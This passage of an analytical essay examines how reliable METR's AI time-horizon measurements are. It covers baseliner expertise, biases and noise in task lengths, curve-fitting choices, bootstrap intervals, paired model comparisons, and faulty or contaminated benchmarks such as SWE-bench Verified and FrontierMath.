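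He also objects that METR paid baseliners by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. This objection is doubtful, because METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. The success bonus was half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the speed bonus, for finishing first, was the full rate multiplied by that average. At $80 an hour, on a task that averages four hours, someone who succeeds in four hours earns $480, or $120 an hour. Taking six hours earns $640, but only $107 an hour. Finishing first in three hours earns $720, or $240 an hour. Working slowly therefore earns more only for someone who has no other task to move on to. Ho, drawing on an appendix to METR's paper, reports the opposite problem, that the pay encouraged baseliners to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

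Witkin has much better evidence that the baseliners lacked expertise. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do a routine network operation. METR also tested models on real issues from its own code and had both baseliners and its engineers fix the same issues. The engineers, who maintained that code, were 5 to 18 times faster than the baseliners.

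If that ratio applied to the whole suite, a five-hour horizon would shrink to between 17 minutes and an hour of a specialist's time. It probably doesn't apply in full, because METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge, and the issues in its own code needed a lot. But for some forecasts, the specialist's time is clearly the right comparison. The AI Futures Project's automated coder has to replace engineers who already know their company's code, so a horizon measured in a newcomer's hours overstates how close AI is to doing that. Someone deciding whether to hire a freelancer for a self-contained job should use the newcomer's hours.

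### When a constant bias stops being constant

Witkin's readers answered that overstating every task length by the same factor would not change the doubling time, and METR's paper had made much the same point. If every task length is *c* times too long, every model's horizon is also *c* times too long. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up by log *c* without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time.

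This is correct, but it applies only to the doubling time. A tenfold error in the horizon equals 3.3 doublings. If a forecast's threshold is in true expert hours, that error moves the forecast date by about 23 months with METR's original seven-month doubling time, or 13 months with a four-month doubling time.

Witkin answers that the bias isn't constant. He argues that a simple task takes everyone about the same time, while a specialist might finish a "long" task in a small fraction of a newcomer's time. If so, correcting the lengths would shorten the long tasks most, and AI would have progressed more slowly than the chart shows.

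In a simple model, the measured length is *k* · *t*^*a*, where *t* is the true length and *a* is above 1 if the overestimate grows with length. Measured horizons then grow too fast, and the true doubling time is *a* times the measured one. If the shortest lengths in METR's suite are right and the longest are ten times too long, the longest task is really 1,000 times as long as the shortest instead of 10,000. That makes *a* 4/3, so a measured doubling time of seven months should be 9.3 months. The METR author likewise argues that, with such a wide range of lengths, even an error that grows with length wouldn't affect the long-run doubling time much.

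The defence is far weaker for a recent stretch of the trend. Going from one hour to sixteen is only four doublings. If METR has overestimated the length of the sixteen-hour tasks by a further factor of two compared with the one-hour tasks, there were only three doublings, and a doubling time of four months becomes 5.3 months. Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured baseline, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort how much progress appeared to speed up in 2025. The forecasters who shortened their doubling times in April 2026 were relying on this stretch.

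The direction of the bias is unclear. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the measured length of short tasks by a factor of 1.3 to 4 but hardly affects a day-long task, so it makes the measured trend too shallow. Witkin cites the overhead as proof of inflated baselines without noticing that it counts against his claim about the slope.

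*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, by a programmer who contributed one task to HCAST, describes how measured task lengths can be wrong in both directions. They can be too short because METR leaves out failed attempts and usually cuts attempts off at about eight hours. A task that takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours would therefore get about the same measured length as one that takes from 1 to 10. They could also easily be too long, because the contributor had to recruit a tester, and METR paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

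When the contributor reran the analysis without the estimated tasks, the trend hardly changed and still implied that AI would complete month-long tasks before 2030. This is good evidence for the 2025 paper, but weaker evidence for measurements of newer models. Removing the tasks probably made little difference because models at the time failed nearly all of them, so it hardly mattered whether METR had estimated one at 10 hours or 18. Models now solve many tasks of that length, so the same errors would matter more.

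Training data may also skew the trend, since later models may have seen more of the tasks. About 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 paper to METR's ratings of this risk, and found 11 families with public solutions and another 10 with public tasks. He infers that almost two thirds of the tasks carry some risk of having been in the training data. His estimate counts families, which differ in size, and models haven't necessarily memorised the public tasks.

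The contributor's first attempt to use only private tasks moved the projected date for month-long tasks to 2039. METR's researchers replied that this had removed every task under a minute, and therefore the early models that anchor the trend. With the short tasks restored, the date was only about half a year later than with the full suite. METR's own version gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, with much wider error bars. Contamination therefore doesn't seem to have produced the long-run trend, though there are too few private tasks to rule out a moderate effect.

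### Tasks from inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often AI agents succeeded at tasks that its researchers gave them. These tasks resemble the work in the forecasts much more closely than any benchmark does. The table compares the methods in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) with METR's.

| | METR's suite | OpenAI's September data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained tasks written for testing | Requests from researchers' daily work |
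| Task length | Time of paid outsiders, or an expert's estimate | Estimate of the time a person would take |
| Judge of success | A scoring program, plus human review for cheating | An AI classifier |
| Human help | None | Allowed; over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks had some |
| Excluded | Failed human attempts, when setting lengths | Tasks with an uncertain outcome |

An update on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration*, estimated how often agents completed work on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research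 tasks* adds 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single horizon for "AI research" averages over all these kinds of work, so it changes whenever researchers delegate a different mix. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

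Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) uses these figures to argue that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. He estimates that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long, after raising OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. From a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini Argon model, he gets about nine minutes. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one.

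Different definitions could account for much of this gap. Naam's benchmark figures are capability-index scores converted to hours with the five-point rule of thumb, not METR measurements. A 33-fold gap from 16 minutes implies a benchmark figure of nearly nine hours, but the longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using four hours reduces the gap to 15-fold. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than its baseliners, so if OpenAI estimated how long its own specialists would take, the choice of person might explain the entire remaining gap. OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time a human would take, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

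The definition of success matters too. Unlike a METR task, a researcher's request may have no solution or fixed test, and an AI classifier can misjudge the quality of the work. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work inside OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Errors in the estimated task lengths would flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon further. But forecasts of research automation still need to account for vague requests and broken tools, which are part of the job. Whatever the exact ratio, Naam is right that a benchmark that leaves them out overstates how much of the job AI can do.

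He also claims that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two success rates, treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints).

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 h | Success, 4–8 h | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
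|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, which is a doubling about every five months. That is close to the four to four and a half months that the AI Futures Project had taken from METR's data. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve.

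Naam's claim about growth therefore depends heavily on his choice of 80%. At 50%, OpenAI's data show shorter horizons but a similar rate of growth, much more like the constant bias that METR's defenders described. The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 24, while the 50% horizon would barely change. Naam could use OpenAI's full monthly charts, so his estimate rests on more than these four rates. But it comes from one company's classifier and a changing mix of tasks, and OpenAI revised its method between the two reports. Google published data for only one period, so its chart can't show growth.

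### What "twice as capable" would require

Even if the task lengths were correct and the tasks realistic, it would still be hard to say how big an improvement is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis. Calling one improvement bigger than another requires an interval scale, on which each step always stands for the same amount. Calling a model "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Celsius is an interval scale with no true zero, so 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C. Similarly, if one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that the first is 50% better.

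Hours are a ratio scale for human time, but treating them as units of ability is a problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve. If ability were proportional to hours, the step between these two models would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, the same step is between one and two doublings, after many earlier ones. METR's data can't determine which scale is right for ability, because both show the same measurements. We can therefore use the data to test whether the length of tasks models can complete has doubled, but not whether their ability has.

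The Epoch Capabilities Index looks more promising because it rises in a fairly straight line, but Lewis thinks its intervals come from an assumption. Epoch fits each model's score on each benchmark with

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve. With α set to 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. Another S-shaped function might fit the scores just as well and give different distances. Lewis admits that this would mostly alter the fine detail and leave the broad picture alone.

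Lewis worries more about the benchmarks themselves. Designers build tests to separate current models from those they expect soon, so the tests change as models improve. If new benchmarks covered a narrower or wider range of ability than old ones, the index could show steady progress while real progress slowed down or sped up. Epoch's method can correct for this only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. He adds that METR's horizon and Epoch's index may share this fault. Both showed faster progress from 2024, and many people treat that as two pieces of evidence, but both results could come from the same artefact of how people build tests.

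The argument weakens forecasts less than Lewis's "counsel of despair" might imply. A forecaster can predict when the longest 50% horizon will pass 100 hours, and later check the prediction, without deciding how much ability an hour of horizon represents. Most rankings of models also stay the same. The choice of axis affects extrapolation, since a straight line on one axis is a curve on another, but future measurements can show which line predicted better.

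Claims about acceleration depend much more on the index's scale. The AI Futures Project's large revision in November 2026 relied on METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic's internal index, which is one growth rate divided by another. Such a ratio makes sense only if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. METR's interval covers uncertainty in the two growth rates on that index, but interpreting 1.9 as a speed-up in AI progress itself adds uncertainty about the scale.

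## Checking how precise the number is

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an elevenfold range. The tasks the model can complete half the time could therefore be ones that take a person a short morning or ones that take half a working week. METR's note on the method's limits says its author has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

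### How METR calculates the interval

METR can't build thousands of new task suites to see how much its estimate would vary, so it simulates them from the one suite it has, a method called bootstrapping. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the revised version of METR's original paper, describes a bootstrap with three levels.

A program draws task families at random with replacement. The current suite has about 80 families, and a typical draw repeats some and misses more than a third. The program draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, and then the model's attempts within each task. It fits the success curve to the resampled data and records where the curve crosses 50%. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Opus 4.5, the interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so about 250 rounds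 would fall below it and another 250 above.

Drawing whole families matters because the tasks in a family are alike. One family consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can make a three-by-three crossword has a good chance of making a five-by-five one. Two successes in that family are therefore weaker evidence than two successes on unrelated tasks. If the program drew tasks individually, it would treat both pairs as equally informative, and the interval would be too narrow.

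The interval therefore mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite, and less so luck in the attempts. For its January 2026 release, METR (2026) reran five models on the original tasks with different evaluation software. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270, and the other four changed by 5% to 35%. The new software may have caused some of the difference, but even the total changes are small next to an elevenfold range.

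The interval leaves out several kinds of error. The bootstrap treats every task's length as exact and uses the same logistic curve in every round. It also can't reveal a mistake in the analysis, since every round repeats the mistake. And it treats METR's tasks as a random sample from a larger population, although METR admits that it has no rigid criteria for selecting them.

### The argument about 14 tasks

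Suppose a model solves 7 of 14 tasks. The standard error of its success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 14), or about 13 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 26 points, so the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could be from 24% to 76%. Solving one more task would raise the measured rate by 7 points.

Running the model more often on the same 14 tasks hardly narrows the margin. GPT-5 always solved or always failed about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, so repeating them gives the same results. Given that pattern, more runs would still leave the margin above 20 points.

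The margin of error looks worse when converted to hours. Solving 8 of the 14 tasks instead of 7 raises the odds of success from 1 to 8/6. With a slope β of 0.8, roughly what GPT-5's published horizons imply, the horizon rises by a factor of (8/6)^(1/0.8), or 1.43. A 26-point error would change the horizon by a factor of more than four, which would be the uncertainty if those 14 tasks were the only evidence. METR's error bars have usually been narrower, about a factor of two in each direction, because the fitted curve also uses results on shorter and longer tasks.

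The number 14 comes from *How to game the METR plot*, the December 2025 LessWrong post that complained about "huge updates" in timelines. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original suite contained only 14 tasks of that length. The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but had an estimated 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. It solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

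Most of those six tasks were cybersecurity contests. The writer suspects that Anthropic had, for safety reasons, avoided training the model on hacking. If that guess is right, a company's policy on one subject lowered a figure that people read as general ability. The opposite risk, an inflated figure, is clearer. HCAST's documentation describes the topic of every task, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, even unintentionally.

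The post also questions the curve. It ignores which tasks each model solved and uses only the model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths. Assuming one slope for all models, it still gets a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. The post concludes that steady doubling follows almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve.

The replies to this were convincing. A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the logistic with a crude straight line against the logarithm of task length. The error bars became huge, but the horizons still grew exponentially. The employee's explanation was that METR's task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a fairly steady rate, so equal gains in score multiply the horizon by about the same amount. One commenter gave the raw scores as 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. The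 models' horizons at the time were 94, 138 and 289 minutes, so a gain of nine percentage points corresponded to about a threefold rise in the horizon.

Another commenter had estimated the horizon without a formula. They estimated the success rate at each task length using only tasks of similar length, and kept every length at which they couldn't rule out a rate of 50%. The intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, because tasks far from the horizon no longer helped to locate it, but the trend was similar. The post's writer then became more inclined to think that the logistic fit doesn't matter for the trend.

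None of these replies makes a single model's horizon more reliable. One commenter compared Opus 4.5's success rates in each band of task lengths with the earlier trend and judged the model to be one or two months ahead of the trend, while its headline horizon was 4.5 months ahead. The commenter was only reading the charts by eye, but we would expect a gap like that if a few extra successes on long tasks had shifted the curve.

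### Changing the curve

In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how much the results depend on its modelling choices. It began with the regularization mistake, whose correction had cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The software had fitted h and β to the recorded successes and failures while also keeping β² small, which made every curve too flat. Strong models succeed on most tasks in the suite, and a flatter curve through those high success rates falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their estimated 50% horizons were too long. Weak models fail most tasks, so the flattening made their 50% horizons too short. It also lowered the 80% horizons of nearly all models.

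METR then considered whether a logistic curve is the right one to fit. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail at tasks that should be trivial. These failures have a large effect on the fit because the penalty for each one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it. The penalty is 0.7 for failing a task with a predicted success rate of 50%, and 6.9 for failing one with a predicted rate of 99.9%. The fitting method reduces these large penalties by flattening the curve, which again raises the 50% horizon of a strong model and lowers its 80% horizon.

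METR tried eleven alternatives. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, and another gave every model the same slope. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or averaged the results on tasks of similar length instead of using a formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the results on the missing family. The logistic with a common slope did best, slightly ahead of METR's standard curve and several others, which performed about equally. The 12-hour 50% horizon that people quote for Opus 4.6 comes from the standard curve, while the common-slope curve gives about 8 hours 20 minutes.

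Nguyen and Fithian changed a different assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a flexible curve relating the two. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the flat stretch, a slight change in ability moves the horizon a long way, so exact horizons there mean little. Their estimates predicted held-out results better, which is a good reason to take the flat stretch seriously.

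### The dispute over 80% horizons

The 80% horizon depends even more on the statistical model. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis with replies from METR researchers, refitted METR's results with item response theory, the technique behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. An "80% horizon" can therefore mean either the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of *average* difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at *random*. The second figure is lower because hard tasks reduce the average success rate more than easy ones can raise it.

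For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes by the average-task definition and 0.8 minutes by the random-task definition. METR had reported about 15 minutes. The writer first argued that METR's published 80% horizons were about ten times too long for practical purposes, because people delegate actual tasks, not average ones.

METR's researchers agreed that the random-task definition is right but replied that their method already comes close to it. METR fits its curve to every task at each length, hard and easy together, so the spread in difficulty already flattens the curve. The writer admitted being wrong to say that METR measures the average task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model using the random-task definition, and his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis's figures were so low because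 it included tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated, and so counted errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty.

For what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes by the random-task definition, and METR gave 42 minutes. Doubling METR's figure, as the statistician's results would suggest, gives well over an hour. These serious attempts to estimate the same quantity from largely the same data differ by more than a factor of ten. The 80% horizon is less precise than the 50% horizon, even though it may look like the more cautious number to quote.

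### Noise in the task lengths

METR also estimated the error in its task lengths. It compared people who had completed the same task and found that about 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging the times from four successful attempts reduces that factor to about 1.7. Where METR had both an expert's estimate and measured times, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. But it had no measured times for most of its longest tasks.

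Even random errors in the estimates of task length push the longest horizons upwards. Of the tasks listed at 20 hours, some really take 20 hours, and others take 10 but have inflated estimates. Few can be 40-hour tasks with estimates that are too low, because the suite contains hardly any tasks that long. The longest tasks are therefore shorter on average than their listed lengths, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. The 80% horizon is biased downwards, because some tasks listed as short are really long, and failures on those tasks make the model look less reliable than it is.

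METR first checked this by treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. That lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some horizons were still above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths can't be the whole explanation.

The other check was a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the recorded lengths, but it is easy to add more errors and see what happens. METR multiplied the task lengths by random factors, made 200 noisier data sets at each level of added noise, and fitted the horizon on each. It then fitted the relationship

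horizon with added noise / original horizon = e^(bλ)

where λ is the amount of added noise and b is how strongly the horizon responds to it. At λ = 1, the added noise is as large as the noise METR thinks is already there. Setting λ to −1 extends the relationship backwards to lengths without noise, which gives the original horizon multiplied by e^(−b). For Opus 4.6, an extra dose of noise raised the horizon by a factor of about 1.57 on average. Dividing 12 hours by 1.57 gives 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%.

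The table below shows Opus 4.6's results with four of the curves. The "before" values are calculated from METR's adjusted figures and percentage changes, so they are approximate, except for the standard curve's 12 hours.

| Curve | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min |
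| Logistic with a common slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull curve | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min |

The four curves agree much better after the adjustment. The table also shows that the corrections overlap. Switching to a common slope takes off about 30%, and adjusting for noise then takes off only another 6%. Subtracting a third for the curve and another third for the task lengths would therefore take off too much.

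METR concluded that adjusting for noise could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by perhaps 25% to 40%, but that range is very uncertain. When METR added extra noise, individual simulations showed anything from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon, and METR can't rule out a true reduction from 0% to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to the 50% horizon.

Other errors in the human times have the opposite effect. In an independent reanalysis from November 2026, ErnestScribbler counted the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The same increase would raise the adjusted figure of 7 hours 38 minutes to about 10 to 11 hours, though the two corrections may not simply multiply. If METR also used the ordinary mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean, the task lengths would be about 25% longer.

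ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%. But if all the baseliners were faster or slower than the intended worker by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and timing more people of the same kind would not fix that. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Giving the harder tasks to stronger baseliners could change it, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether METR had done so.

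### Near the top of the suite

METR can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only when the suite includes both shorter tasks that the model mostly solves and longer tasks that it mostly fails. The January 2026 suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so for a model like Opus 4.6 there is very little data at the long-task end of the curve, and the estimated horizon depends heavily on the slope fitted to shorter tasks.

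In an extreme case, a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and the suite contains nothing longer. The formula for the curve then gives a 50% horizon of 9^(1/β) hours, where β is the slope. That is about 11 hours if β is 0.9 and about 39 hours if β is 0.6. Nobody has tested the model on tasks of either length, and the difference comes entirely from a slope estimated on shorter tasks.

METR showed that this happens with real data. It changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. This made the record strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test. A handful of results on tasks that take a few minutes shouldn't have much bearing on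 whether a model can do a day and a half of work.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, contrasts this with ordinary benchmarks, where saturated scores bunch together just below the maximum. When a model nears the top of METR's suite, the upper end of its interval rises sharply instead, because too few failures remain to limit the estimate. Opus 4.6's interval extended to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy," and his colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

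More long tasks help. When METR added some in January 2026, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to time. Lee puts the cost of one person's attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. The longer tasks in the November 2026 suite should help measure the time horizons of today's models. If METR had to estimate how long most of those tasks take people, though, those estimates remain a source of error.

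METR concluded from its March analysis that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside the published intervals, and that task selection is still the largest source of uncertainty. Both points seem right, but the first is not very reassuring, because an interval from 5 to 66 hours would contain almost any plausible answer. Most of METR's variations also lowered recent 50% horizons. Someone who needs a single figure for Opus 4.6 on this suite should probably use one below 12 hours, perhaps 8 to 11, even though 12 is well inside the interval.

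### Long trends and neighbouring models

Wide intervals matter much less for a trend over many years. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025), an increase by a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings. If the estimate for o3 were wrong by a factor of two, the total would change by only one doubling.

The errors are also largely shared across models. If METR picked tasks that are easy for AI, that would act like a constant bias in task lengths and leave the slope about the same. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope than in any one horizon. Their doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240, which is much narrower than the elevenfold range for Opus 4.5.

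The trend is harder to estimate precisely over recent periods because they contain fewer models and fewer doublings. For models since 2023, the January 2026 release gave a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. For models since 2024, it gave 89 days and no interval. Kwa and colleagues had already said they had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025, which was based on seven frontier models.

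Models with neighbouring scores are even harder to tell apart. In the January 2026 release, the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 was little more than half a doubling, and their intervals mostly overlapped. The METR author who wrote the note on limits sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

One model can be better than another even if their intervals overlap. METR calculates each model's interval separately, and most of the width comes from uncertainty about whether the suite is easy or hard. Both models are tested on the same suite, so much of that uncertainty cancels out in a direct comparison.

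A paired comparison takes the difference between two models' results on each task and averages those differences. Suppose model A solves 7 of 14 tasks and model B solves the same 7 and 2 more, so B's success rate is 14 percentage points higher. If the models had attempted separate sets of 14 tasks, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 36 points. Because they attempted the same tasks and differed on only two, the margin is about 18 points.

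The gain is similar in METR's data. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results across tasks. When two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of *r*, pairing multiplies the margin on their difference by √(1 − *r*). At a correlation of 0.73, that factor is 0.52, so pairing cuts the margin roughly in half.

Pairing can't make up for a very small sample. In the example, the 14-point difference is still smaller than the 18-point margin. Only the two tasks on which the models differ help show which is better, and if the models were evenly matched, both tasks would favour the same one half the time. It would take six such tasks, all favouring the same model, to bring the chance of such a one-sided result below 5%.

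In January 2026, METR used paired tests to compare its old and new evaluation software. o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with the new (interval 39 to 150). These intervals largely overlap, but the paired test on task scores showed that o3 did significantly better with the old software, as did GPT-4o. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

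The same approach would work for horizons. In each round of the bootstrap, the program could fit both models to the same draw of tasks and record the ratio of their horizons. The middle 95% of those ratios would give an interval for how many times as long one model's horizon is as the other's. The interval would probably still be fairly wide, since the METR author describes the error bars for relative comparisons as only "a bit smaller".

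Pairing also removes only the errors that affect both models equally. Noise in the task lengths hardly changes the 50% horizons of older models but may greatly inflate Opus 4.6's, and with it the ratio between them. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. A paired comparison of their task scores could show fairly convincingly that Opus 4.6 was better on METR's tasks, but the estimate that its horizon was twice as long would still depend on the curve and on the lengths assigned to a few very long tasks.

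## Checking the tasks and repeating the measurement

The margins of error discussed so far all assume that correct solutions pass, wrong ones fail, and the model has not seen the answers beforehand. Several well-known benchmarks did badly on these points when their owners or users checked them, often long after AI companies had started quoting the scores.

### Faulty tasks behind well-known scores

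SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and change requests from open-source software projects. The model edits the code, and automated tests check whether the edit works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

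The 59.4% applies only to problems that models often failed, where we would expect to find faulty tests, and not to the whole benchmark. Those 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full set, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. That is still a lot for a benchmark that people use to rank models. A model that scores 80% solves only ten more problems than one that scores 78%, and about eight times that many are known to be faulty.

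Faulty tests also give a bigger advantage to models that have seen leaked problems. If a test looks for a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentions, a good programmer who fixes the bug but picks another name will fail, while a model that saw the original fix in training may well pass. A higher score on problems like this is better evidence of memory than of skill.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer, harder benchmark of the same type, and found faults in about 30% of its tasks.

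Epoch AI released a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the corrected tier. That score is not directly comparable with scores on the original 50 problems.

Errors like these can also make AI look worse than it is. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, while a weak model loses nothing because it would have failed anyway. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, even a perfect model scores only 90%. Progress then seems to level off near the top, and scores jump when the keys are corrected, even though the models haven't changed.

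METR's suite had faults too. For the January 2026 version, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, usually because of a confusing description, a mistake in the scoring program, or an easy way to get the score without doing the work. So within a year, METR had removed or changed about a third of the tasks behind its first chart. To its credit, it found these faults itself and published the counts unprompted. But it did not separate the effect of the repairs from that of the 73 tasks it added at the same time, so we can't tell how much the faults had distorted the old horizons.

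### Leaked answers and familiar kinds of task

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering them. Companies can also train a model on thousands of new problems that resemble the benchmark's. The model then gets better at that type of problem without training on the test questions, but its score becomes a poor guide to its ability at anything else.

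Training towards familiar types of task is hard to avoid, because companies have good reasons to do it even if they don't care about benchmarks. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Newsroom America explains that this method suits coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Benchmark designers choose such tasks for much the same reason.

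Evaluators can check for contamination by comparing results on public and private tasks. METR keeps most of its tasks private. In the January 2026 suite, 34 of the 228 tasks have public statements and solutions, including all five of the RE-Bench machine-learning problems. The public listings include a request that developers not train on them. In its March 2026 analysis, METR recalculated the horizons without those 34 tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, with some rising and others falling. If leaked answers explained the horizons on the chart, removing the public tasks should have lowered nearly all of them.

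The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. To find out why, METR looked at the only six public tasks on which the previous model, Opus 4.5, had not succeeded every time.

| Public task | Collection | Opus 4.5 success | Opus 4.6 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local research | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
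| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Code contests in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

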